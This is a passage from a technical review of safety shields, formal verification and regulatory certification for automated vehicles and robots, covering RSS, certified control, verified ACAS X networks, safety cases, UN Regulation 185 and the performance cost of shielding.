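Legal safety is a minimum. The fifth RSS rule requires a car to avoid any accident it can without causing another, whoever is to blame. Pek's shield stops assuming that people will follow a rule once it detects them breaking it, and engineers can remove the assumption earlier. In one of Pek's recorded scenes, a man was looking at his phone while walking along the pavement. Before the man stepped into the road, Pek removed the assumption that he would obey the rule against crossing in front of traffic, and the car slowed in time.

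But a person decided to drop the rule, for one pedestrian in one recording. Chrisley asks how a car would know when to drop it, for example when children are nearby but the map shows no school. If the shield dropped the rule for everyone, the car would have to slow down for every pedestrian on the pavement.

Chrisley also objects that the car is allowed to take only legal paths, even if a harmless infraction would prevent a serious crash. Engineers could allow some infractions in an emergency, but they would have to show that these manoeuvres didn't endanger anyone else.

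I find no way for the proof alone to settle this objection.

A proof of legal safety shows that the car won't cause a collision, but only crash data can measure how many people are hurt, because that also depends on how often others break the rules and how well the car responds when they do.

### Freezing in a crowd

A robot that makes no assumptions about how people will move must allow for every movement that those around it could make, so it may find no safe path and stop. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010.

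Suppose a delivery robot can brake at 1 m/s² and anyone nearby might walk towards it at 2 m/s. To be passively safe at speed v, it must be at least v²/2 + 2v from the nearest person. It can therefore travel at up to 0.45 m/s when one metre from someone, and at up to 0.14 m/s when 30 cm away. A passively safe robot can move slowly through a crowd, but it could not enter the crowd at all if it also had to rule out contact while standing still.

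Cars have a milder form of the problem. Krasowski warns that standing still at a junction may be the only action a shield can verify if the specification is loosely written. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, expected Pek's method to produce low speeds and stop-go driving. McDermid noted that the car in one published example was on a fail-safe path more than half the time, which could make it a nuisance and possibly a danger to others.

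The 1.64% intervention rate on the Munich recordings suggests that the shield is less restrictive in everyday traffic. But the recordings are of a human driver who anticipated what others would do, so a planner that was worse at anticipating would probably trigger the shield more often. The section on performance costs discusses how much such caution slows traffic as a whole.

Trautman and Krause argued that a robot has to count on people in a crowd making room for one another, so better forecasts of each person's path would not be enough. A planner can learn how people usually make room, but a guarantee based on learned behavior can only be probabilistic. The rules of RSS instead specify the cooperation expected from others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a careful driver may sometimes affect other people, since otherwise a car could change lanes only where nobody would need to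 adjust their speed.

### Several shielded machines

If every road user follows RSS and its assumptions hold, there are no accidents, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". But the absence of accidents does not guarantee that traffic keeps moving. Even when their shields work as designed, two robots that meet at a narrow doorway can wait for each other for ever.

The deadlock occurs because each shield must choose safe actions separately. Each robot can go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is for both to go. A central shield that has access to both choices can allow the other three combinations. Two shields that can't communicate must each allow only actions that are safe whatever the other allows, so at most one of them can permit its robot to go. If the shields are identical and treat the robots alike, neither can permit its robot to go.

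Designers can break the tie in advance with a priority rule, such as giving way to the right. Under that rule, four cars that reach a crossroads together can still block one another, each waiting for the car on its right, so designers also need a way to resolve such cycles. They must also decide what happens when the robot with priority breaks down in the doorway.

A central shield avoids these problems but has to consider every combination of actions. With five actions each, two robots have 25 combinations and six have 15,625. In 2021, Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed a compromise that divides the environment among several shields, each responsible for the robots currently in its part. In 2022, Daniel Melcer and colleagues showed how to split a central shield into separate ones that need no communication while the robots are running. This keeps the robots safe but can make the shields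 less permissive, as in the doorway example.

Machines from different manufacturers also need compatible assumptions. Suppose the rear car in the RSS example keeps its 40.4 m gap, which was calculated on the assumption that the car ahead can't brake harder than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², its stopping distance is 5 m shorter, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s, even though both cars may have followed their own rules.

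Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that developers of automated vehicles must consider, such as how hard the car ahead might brake and how long a driver might take to respond. But it does not require RSS or prescribe a single set of values, so two manufacturers can follow the standard and still choose different values for the same road.

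## What the no-collision proof assumes

Limits on what other road users do are one of seven premises behind the claim that a shielded machine never collides. In full, the argument runs:

1. The machine is in the certified set when the shield takes control.
2. The model is conformant, so it predicts every motion the machine can make.
3. The true state lies within the error bounds of the sensed state.
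4. Every check finishes on time, and a machine that is safe at each decision is also safe in between.
5. The brakes, motors and steering do what the shield commands.
6. Other people and vehicles stay within their assumed limits.
7. The software on the machine computes what the proof describes.

Therefore, no collision occurs.

The no-collision conclusion follows from the premises by induction, so if a collision happens, at least one premise was false. The chance that some premise fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are related. If each of the seven premises fails once in a million hours, the upper limit is seven failures per million hours, 7,000 times the commercial aviation limit of one per billion hours. The sum includes failures of the sensors, brakes and software, but not of the policy.

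### Proofs that a computer can check

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is the formal language behind the KeYmaera proofs mentioned in earlier sections. A safety claim in dL usually has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

Ctrl is the controller's choice of action, and Plant is the physical motion until the next decision. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if Init is true at the start, Safe is true however long the machine operates.

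In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the example of a train that must not pass a point e on the track. The train, at position x and speed v, may always brake at rate B. It may accelerate only if it will still have room to stop when the next decision comes after T, the longest time allowed. This is the rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved for ground robots. The proof, again by induction, shows that x + v²/(2B) ≤ e always holds. Ctrl leaves the choice between permitted actions open, so the proof covers any policy that chooses only permitted actions.

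Several of the seven premises appear in the formula. Init is the starting condition, and Plant contains the model of motion, the strength of the brakes and the time limit T. The proof also assumes perfect sensors, because x and v are the train's true position and speed.

### Starting in the certified set

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives an example of a system that starts too late. ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft is on a collision course. In one simulated encounter, the other aircraft comes within the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km), and the system immediately commands a turn. The two aircraft still nearly collide because the one using the system is slow.

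Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can begin earlier. A shield can also run its usual check when someone switches it on, and withhold control from the policy until the check passes. That works for a parked car, but an aircraft already in flight can't wait, so its designers must make sure it detects other aircraft early enough.

### A model that includes every real motion

The car's shield assumes brakes that deliver at least 8 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the shield still lets it get within about 25 m of the lorry before braking. The car then hits the lorry at about 12 m/s, even though the shield's calculations were correct for the braking it assumed.

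Engineers can record how the real car moves and widen the model until it includes every recording. But as with crash-free test drives, a finite number of recordings can't rule out worse behavior that wasn't recorded. Engineers can also assume braking of only 5 m/s² everywhere, but the car then has to keep 40 m away even on a dry road.

Adaptive shielding starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as the machine gathers data. In one of Feng and colleagues' models, a train that receives the command u actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield stores a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and relies on braking of

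(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

Suppose a car with B = 8 m/s² starts with bounds of 0.6 and 0.5 m/s². It can rely on 0.6 × 8 − 0.5 = 4.3 m/s² of braking and needs 46.5 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.2 m/s², it can rely on 0.9 × 8 − 0.2 = 7 m/s² and needs 28.6 m.

Engineers prove once that the shield is safe whenever the bounds are true. The bounds appear in the proof as symbols, so they don't have to redo it when the values change. They also prove that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe, so new data can't leave the machine without a safe action.

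Since the measurements are noisy, any new bound has some chance of being wrong. The machine therefore has a limit on its total probability of failure, such as one in a million, and each update uses up part of it. Averaging measurements reduces the margin an update needs for a given chance of error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², an update with a one in 100 million chance of error needs a margin of about 2.8 m/s² after one measurement, but only 0.28 m/s² after averaging 100. Once the limit is reached, the bounds stay fixed and the shield keeps using them.

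A learned policy can decide when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but the shield hides the measured values from the policy. Otherwise, the policy could measure the brakes many times and keep only the most favourable results. For a similar reason, the shield doesn't reuse a measurement in a later decision cycle.

Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of any violation during the whole run stays within the budget, provided the machine starts safely and the environment fits the model. The model requires the train's response to be linear, θ and φ to stay constant, and the noise to follow a bell curve of known width. A patch of ice breaks the second condition because it changes θ at once. For a quantity that varies along the track, such as its slope, the researchers assume a limit on how much it can change per metre, and the shield loosens its bound as the train moves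 away from the last measurement. The change at the edge of an icy patch could exceed that limit too.

### Evidence the shield can check

Errors in perception are harder to bound than errors in braking. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues describe dashcam footage of a Tesla on Autopilot nearly hitting a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a reflection along the barrier for a lane line. A shield that relied on the same software would have used the same false lane line.

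Chow and colleagues concluded that giving the shield its own, simpler perception system wouldn't work. They want a monitor to be verifiable, meaning simple enough to prove correct; "honest", meaning that it intervenes only when necessary; and sound, meaning that it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions. Automatic emergency braking may brake too late, so it isn't sound. A monitor based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be honest and sound, but it depends on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

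Snow shows why the three properties conflict. LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. If a simple monitor ignores nearby reflections until they make up 10% of the total, it can miss a motorcycle. With a much lower threshold, snow alone could stop the car. Software that reliably tells snow from motorcycles is too complicated to verify.

Certified control, which researchers at MIT and elsewhere proposed in 2020, gives the difficult part of this task to the main controller. The controller must supply evidence that each action it proposes is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence. To continue straight ahead, for example, the controller selects LiDAR points that lie beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point is evidence of a clear line between the sensor and whatever reflected the pulse. The monitor checks that the points span the lane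 and leave no gap wide enough to hide an obstacle. The sensor signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can't invent points, although it can leave some out.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to simulate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the remaining points. They then made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. This left gaps in the evidence, and the monitor blocked the car. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller.

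A second monitor checked whether proposed lane lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It also rejected correct lines when paint had faded or other cars hid the markings. When the researchers raised one strip of tape above the floor to imitate the barrier incident, a version that also used LiDAR detected that the line wasn't on the ground.

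With certified control, engineers no longer have to trust most of the perception software, but they must still trust the sensors and actuators. With the settings in the LiDAR test, the monitor would detect a 90 cm wide obstacle at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph, but it could miss something narrower, such as a motorcycle. It could also miss a horizontal parking barrier, which can fit between two of the sensor's 16 scan rows. The method is less suited to a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network doesn't produce evidence for the monitor to check, so developers would need separate software to assemble it.

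### Obstacles in uncertain positions

Sometimes the system has detected an obstacle but doesn't know exactly where its edges are. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, surround each obstacle with a "shadow", a region that contains the whole obstacle with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the robot's path avoids every shadow, then

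probability of collision ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

For each obstacle, the algorithm enlarges the shadow until it almost touches the path. A larger shadow is more likely to contain the obstacle, so distant obstacles add almost nothing to the total risk. In one example, the algorithm certified a risk of 0.0022% after only six geometric checks per obstacle. Estimating such a small risk by random simulation would take a very large number of runs.

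Replanning can push the overall risk past the limit, as can applying the limit afresh at every step, because risk accumulates. If a robot passes one obstacle at a 30% risk of collision and then chooses a new path with another 30% risk, its overall risk is 51%. Axelrod and colleagues prevent this by keeping the sum of the risk already taken and the risk still ahead below the limit.

The bound assumes that obstacles have flat faces and that errors in the position and angle of those faces follow a bell curve. It doesn't cover obstacles the system fails to detect.

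### Can anyone prove perception in an open world?

Critics of provable safety argue that missed obstacles are the central problem. A car will eventually encounter objects unlike anything in its training data. Its software can respond cautiously only if it detects that they are unfamiliar, which requires an internal representation that separates them from familiar objects. Nobody can guarantee this separation for objects that nobody has thought of.

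Supporters answer that a guarantee can be conditional. Engineers can list the assumptions about perception, estimate how often each one fails, and measure progress by how much they can shrink the list. They already treat brakes and engines this way. But engineers know most of the ways a brake can fail and can test for them, which is less true of perception.

Certified control offers a better answer, because its LiDAR monitor checks for empty space and doesn't need to recognise objects. An unknown animal reflects a laser pulse just as a car does. This avoids much of the objection for stationary obstacles large enough to detect. It helps less with moving ones, since the car must also predict where they could go. Someone on a new type of electric scooter may move faster than the maximum speed the shield assumes for pedestrians. The monitor also can't tell a paper bag from a rock, so the car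 may brake for both.

The objection therefore rules out any claim of unconditional safety on public roads. It is weaker in a fenced warehouse, where engineers control what the machine can encounter.

### Late checks and weak brakes

When the car was 27.2 m from the lorry at 20 m/s, the shield let it coast because the next decision was due in a tenth of a second. If that decision came a tenth of a second late, the car would be 23.2 m from the lorry and could no longer stop in time.

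Such delays are a realistic risk. Chow and colleagues' lane check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which they consider too slow for a production car but fixable. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found that running a shield at every step took 31 to 40 times as much computation as running the policy alone.

A shield can treat an unfinished check as a failed one and start the backup manoeuvre, as Bastani's does. A separate hardware timer could start the manoeuvre if the whole computer freezes. The proof must also allow for ordinary delays. In the dL train model, the train can move for any time up to T before the next decision, so the proof covers late decisions within that limit and every moment between decisions. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) uses a two-player version of dL in which the opponent can choose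 the delay.

Actuators can fail even when the command arrives on time. If one of two brake circuits fails and halves the car's braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop instead of 25 m. A shield can't restore the lost braking, so designers can either make each circuit strong enough to provide all the braking that the proof assumes, or base the proof on what one circuit can deliver and accept a more cautious car.

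Other road users can also exceed their assumed limits, as the previous section described, and the shield may then have no safe action left.

### From the proof to the running code

If a programmer types v/2b instead of v²/2b, the software calculates a stopping distance of 1.25 m at 20 m/s, when the car needs 25 m. The theorem is still true, but the software no longer matches it. Rounding can also cause a mismatch, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact.

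The ModelPlex tool reduces the first risk by automatically deriving the run-time check from the proved dL model. Engineers still have to trust the compiler, the operating system and the processor, or verify them too. Chow and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. The effort needed to verify that much code is a strong argument for using a monitor as short as 82 lines.

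AI may make such proofs much less work to produce. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies language models to proofs about machines that combine software with continuous motion. If a reliable checker accepts every step of a proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem describes the real machine, because a checker would also accept a correct proof about a car with different brakes. The invalid barrier functions described earlier show how easily engineers can overlook a machine's limits.

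*A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, by Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, adapts a verified fallback controller for aircraft to a physical one-fifth-scale research car. The car's main planner combines progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles into a single score, so it sometimes accepts small safety margins to make better progress. The fallback controller takes over when only a restricted set of actions can still guarantee that the car will be able to avoid a collision.

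The shield is designed to exclude collisions by allowing for uncertainty in how the car and the obstacles move. In demanding simulations, it significantly reduced the number of collisions, which is useful but weaker than excluding them. Any remaining collision would mean that at least one of the proof's seven premises was false in the simulator.

### Proving the policy itself: ACAS X

Engineers can try to prove that the policy never needs a shield. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly with ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The airliner version advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft to turn. Engineers computed the best advice for many situations in advance and stored it in a table. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the ACAS Xu table is over 2 GB,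 too large for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in about 3 MB.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used dL to work out when the airliner system's advice is safe. Their theorem has the same form as the train's. If the first advisory is safe, and the system replaces it only with another safe one, the aircraft never collide. The proof includes an assumption about how quickly the pilot reacts, because the pilot is in effect the actuator. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the approach to an intruder that makes its own decisions.

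*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* compares the proof's safe regions with the real system of the time and reports cases where the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. The proof covered an ideal set of advisories, but the system's table sometimes gave others. Kouskoulas, Gardner and colleagues, who also worked on the verification, point out that companies rarely design industrial systems with verification in mind.

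*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) checked neural networks that give climb and descent advice against the same safe regions. ModelPlex turns the dL proof into a formula that defines the permitted advisories in each situation. A second program then tries to prove that the network's output satisfies the formula for every possible input. If it succeeds, the network is safe for an unlimited time without a shield.

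For an intruder in level flight, the researchers checked the network's advice after each of eight possible previous advisories. They proved the network safe after two of these, "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. After the other six, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the network first advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, then a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, the researchers found unsafe advice even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

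Bak and Tran tested the ACAS Xu networks under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. Their program worked backwards from possible collisions to check whether the networks' advice could have led to them. It usually found a real example in under a minute. In the most worrying one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

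Random simulation would probably have missed many of these failures. When the aircraft started at different heights, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained an average of 0.07 near-collisions, or about one in 21 million encounters. Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision with the original networks. These networks were an early prototype, so the results don't establish that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe.

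A policy proved collision-free needs no extra computation while it runs, and no shield interferes with it. But the proof still depends on assumptions about the starting state, the model, the sensors, the actuators and the behaviour of others. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 artificial neurons, far fewer than the networks that drive cars. A failed proof shows where the policy is dangerous but doesn't supply a safer action.

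Corsi and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained more than 250 policies for each of two simple navigation tasks. On one task, the best five policies had no collisions in 100 trials, yet formal verification found unsafe inputs for all five. The researchers then divided the possible inputs into regions where the policy is provably safe and regions where it might not be, and ran the shield only in the potentially unsafe regions. This kept the guarantee and greatly reduced the computation. However, searching the list of about 60,000 potentially unsafe regions was slow, so they had to merge them into larger ones.

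## Approval by regulators and independent assessors

In mathematics, a certificate is an object, such as a barrier function, whose checked properties imply that a model stays safe. Proving that a shield prevents collisions does not give anyone permission to put a car on the road. An official certificate is a document in which a regulator or testing company confirms that a product meets certain rules. It covers the whole product, including tyres, cameras and software updates, and applies only in the conditions the manufacturer has stated.

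For an automated vehicle, those conditions are called the operational design domain. They cover the places, road types, speeds, weather and lighting in which the system may drive, and the other road users it is likely to encounter. A manufacturer might limit a car to one city district, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 50 km/h.

### The safety case

Manufacturers increasingly apply for approval with a safety case. In Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. The main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe in its city district. The manufacturer breaks this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the car that must stop behind a lorry, part of the safety case could look like this:

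| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The shield passes no action after which the car can't stop in time | The proof, and a review showing that the code matches it |
| The brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² throughout the domain | Tests with worn tyres and a full load, and a maintenance plan |
| The sensors detect a stopped vehicle early enough | Track and road trials, and a study of missed detections |
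| Every check finishes within a tenth of a second | An analysis of the longest possible computing time |
| The car does not drive outside its domain | Tests in rain, at dusk and at the district boundary |
| The company will find and fix problems after launch | Audits and a system for reporting incidents |

The proof supports only the first claim. An assessor can accept the whole proof and still refuse approval, for example because the manufacturer tested the brakes only on new tyres.

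### Why a shield helps an applicant

*Assessment of the certifiability for the relevant standards* (Camus, 2019) explains why learned software fits badly into traditional safety standards. These standards require engineers to write explicit requirements, work out the correct response to every possible input and test the product against them. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a bus in a camera image. Camus gives the example of a neural network that recognises a bus in one picture but not in an almost identical one.

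A shield is much easier to specify because engineers can state its main requirement in one sentence, such as "only pass actions that leave the car able to stop before the obstacle". They can then test the code against that requirement or prove that the code meets it.

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and whether someone could still prevent the harm. The rating is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management. Failing to brake for a lorry at speed, with no driver to take over, would probably be rated D.

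Engineers can split a level D requirement between two components. They can develop the shield to level D and the policy under ordinary quality management, or they can develop two components to level B. Either way, the components must be sufficiently independent that one fault can't disable both.

In aviation, the industry standard ASTM F3269 covers designs like the Simplex architecture. It was first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft systems. Engineers apply the strict requirements to the monitor, the switch and the backup, which limit what the unverified controller can do. Because F3269 is an industry standard, an applicant still needs the aviation authority to accept it for the specific aircraft.

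The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows for a shield in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. EASA asks applicants for evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance on new data. If too much risk remains, applicants can add another layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches control to a conventional backup. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not fully autonomous ones.

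### When the division fails

Splitting the requirements doesn't work if the policy and the shield can fail for the same reason. Suppose the policy and the shield have separate sensors, and each set misses a stopped lorry once in 10,000 approaches. If the failures are independent, both sets miss it once in 100 million approaches. If the policy and the shield share a camera instead, both miss the lorry once in 10,000 approaches, and the shield offers no protection against that failure.

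Separate sensors aren't necessarily independent. If fog blinds both sets in one approach out of 100,000, the combined failure rate is about a thousand times higher than a calculation that assumes independence would give. A shared power supply, map or computer causes the same problem, so an assessor will look for anything the two components have in common.

The division also fails if the shield depends on a learned perception system, because that system must then meet the strict requirements too, which the applicant hoped to avoid. Certified control, in which a monitor checks LiDAR evidence, reduces this problem because the monitor doesn't have to rely on the object-recognition software.

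A shield can also create hazards. If it brakes a car hard on a motorway because of a false detection, the vehicle behind may hit the car. The safety case therefore has to cover unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones, and show that the backup manoeuvre is safe throughout the operating domain.

### The UnCoVerCPS assessment

UnCoVerCPS was an EU-funded research project on machines that verify their own plans while running. Its automated car checked planned paths in much the same way as Pek's shield. Near the end of the project, Camus assessed how well these methods would satisfy the safety standards for cars.

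He used two standards because they cover different causes of accidents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, covers accidents in which everything works as designed, as when a working camera fails to recognise a lorry in low sun. SOTIF was still a preliminary specification in 2019, and ISO published it as a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022.

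SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Engineers try to make the known dangerous scenarios safe by improving the car or restricting where it may drive. They also search for unknown dangerous ones, partly by testing in varied, random conditions. On-the-fly verification can help with both tasks because it checks the situation the car is in, whether or not an engineer anticipated it.

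For each activity in the two standards, Camus rated how much the project's methods could help. His ratings add up as follows:

| Rating | SOTIF | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| High potential | 2 | 0 |
| High potential, but also problematic | 2 | 4 |
| Medium potential | 9 | 1 |
| Neutral | 6 | 15 |

A "problematic" rating means a method could jeopardise certification, for example because it is immature. On-the-fly verification received five of the six mixed ratings. Camus considers it the project's most important contribution, but it needs protection from faults elsewhere in the car's software. Simulation tools received most of the medium ratings.

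A shield leaves much of the approval process unchanged. The steps rated neutral include identifying hazards, evaluating risk and setting the criteria for releasing the car. A proof can show that the car meets a stated limit, but people still have to decide which risks are acceptable.

Camus recommends a generalised Simplex architecture, in which the primary channel can use artificial intelligence and a simpler "safing" channel plans the backup manoeuvre. He would put the project's most provable algorithms in the safing channel.

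He also examines the software tools. ISO 26262 classifies development tools by whether they could introduce or miss an error and how likely engineers are to notice it. CORA, the project's tool for verifying machines with nonlinear motion, falls into the class that needs the most evidence of reliability. Code that runs in the car has to meet the requirements for embedded software instead. Camus suggests that the online version of CORA might need something like ASIL B, depending on the vehicle. That would be too low if the shield alone had to satisfy an ASIL D requirement, so he seems to assume that other components share the responsibility.

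Timing is another weakness, because an assessor needs an upper limit on how long each check can take, and that limit was uncertain for several of the project's methods. Camus advises engineers to write the on-board control software in fixed time steps, which makes the limit easier to establish. He thinks models that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions are useful for design but too immature for safety-critical software in the car.

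Overall, he concludes that nobody can say in general whether a car built this way is certifiable, because certification concerns the complete system. The project did not address perception, which he calls "probably the weakest link in the control loop". The assessment was one of the project's own reports, not an independent approval, and the people who accepted it included Matthias Althoff, whose work on online verification it evaluates. The project had an interest in a more positive conclusion, which makes this limited one more convincing.

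### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that manufacturers must provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". They must also have their safety management audited, show that their tests are credible, record safety data and monitor their vehicles after launch. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

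The January 2026 draft of the rules, which Sidley quotes, says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it does not require a proof that no collision can occur. This requirement resembles legal safety, since it covers only collisions that the car causes. The draft also requires the system to try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The final wording may differ, since a February proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* would amend the provisions on crash causation.

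A shield that guarantees legal safety would be useful evidence but not enough by itself, because the manufacturer has to show that its car responds at least as well as a competent driver, who also allows for people who break the rules. The draft doesn't mandate a particular technology, so a car without any formal proof could also win approval if its other evidence is strong enough.

This flexibility leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, and the comparison with a human driver is also open to interpretation. Under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and could use different methods. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with quite different evidence.

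UN Regulation No. 185 is one of the two legal texts that contain the rules, and it applies to countries in a 1958 agreement. It was not yet law when news reports called the rules "adopted", and a notice dated 30 July 2026 still describes it as a draft (United Nations, 2026). It becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties to the agreement (at least 13) object within six months. The official in charge of the working group's secretariat expects it to take effect in January 2027. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

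Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a vehicle approved in one country in the others. The United States, Canada and China voted for matching rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and lets each country decide how to bring the rules into its own law. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into those standards.

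The EU already has an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to document that their systems are free from unreasonable safety risks. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

### What NVIDIA has had certified

NVIDIA uses its Alpamayo driving model as the policy and independent safety checks as the shield. This pairing is part of a larger safety system called Halos, which also includes redundant hardware and protections in the operating system.

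NVIDIA says that Halos is built on development processes certified by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, and that outside assessors have examined parts of the system. It does not mention a certificate for Alpamayo itself. A process certificate is evidence that engineers followed suitable procedures to specify, build and test the software, but it does not measure how often the finished car would hit something.

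NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory that checks whether other companies have integrated the Halos safety components correctly. The laboratory issues its own certificates, which companies can use to support an application for independent certification. A carmaker still needs evidence for its own vehicle, with its own brakes, sensor positions and operating domain.

### Machinery and Oxa's port tractor

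A driverless tractor that moves trailers around a port is subject to machinery law when it stays off public roads. In the EU, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of many machines can assess their own products and declare them compliant, but the regulation requires an outside assessment for certain safety functions that use machine learning.

Paul Newman, the founder of the British company Oxa, said that machines relying on machine learning for safety functions "can no longer be self-declared" (Browning, 2026, *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*). The legal text is narrower, referring to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It is therefore arguable whether the text covers a neural network that stops learning before the machine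 goes on sale.

The wording gives manufacturers another reason to consider a conventional shield. If a laser scanner and simple verified software stop the tractor whenever something gets too close, and a learned policy only chooses the route, the manufacturer could argue that no safety function depends on machine learning. It would still have to show that the policy couldn't override the shield.

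Oxa chose to use AI for the safety functions. On 9 December, Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reported that TÜV SÜD had certified the company's first terminal tractor under the new regulation. The assessment covered protection against tampering and the use of AI in safety-related functions, including perception and collision avoidance. According to Oxa, this was the first machine TÜV SÜD had certified in which AI performs such functions.

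The certificate covers one configuration of one vehicle, so it doesn't extend to the other types of vehicle Oxa plans to put its system in in 2027. It also doesn't show that a particular port is safe for the tractor, because each operator has to assess the risks at its own site. Oxa takes legal responsibility as manufacturer of the complete machine, including parts made by others. The first tractors are going to Dubai, where EU machinery law doesn't apply.

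Neither report describes a separate shield or a proof that the tractor can't collide with anything. The certification is therefore evidence that an assessor can accept AI in a safety function, but not that the assessor thought the AI could never cause a collision.

Press reports can also make an assessment sound broader than it was. In July 2025, Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reported that the German company Fernride had received certification for an autonomous terminal tractor under the old directive. TÜV SÜD (2025) said it had assessed the tractor's safety and cybersecurity concept, and that this prepared the way for further steps towards the CE mark, which a machine needs for sale in the EU. An assessor can approve a concept before anyone has shown that the finished machine implements it correctly.

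## The performance cost of certified constraints

An approved machine still has to do its job well, and a shield can make it slower. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because any safe car has to slow down behind a slower lorry. The rest depends on how much the engineers can prove and how well the policy works with its shield.

### Three separate losses

Comparing a shielded machine with a planner that ignores collisions lumps several losses together. Four returns are enough to separate them:

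- J_free is the best return of any policy, including policies that cause collisions.
- J_safe is the best return of any policy that rules out collisions.
- J_cert is the best return of any policy that uses only verified-safe actions.
- J_actual is the return of the policy the machine really has, with its shield switched on.

The whole gap is then

J_free − J_actual = (J_free − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_cert) + (J_cert − J_actual)

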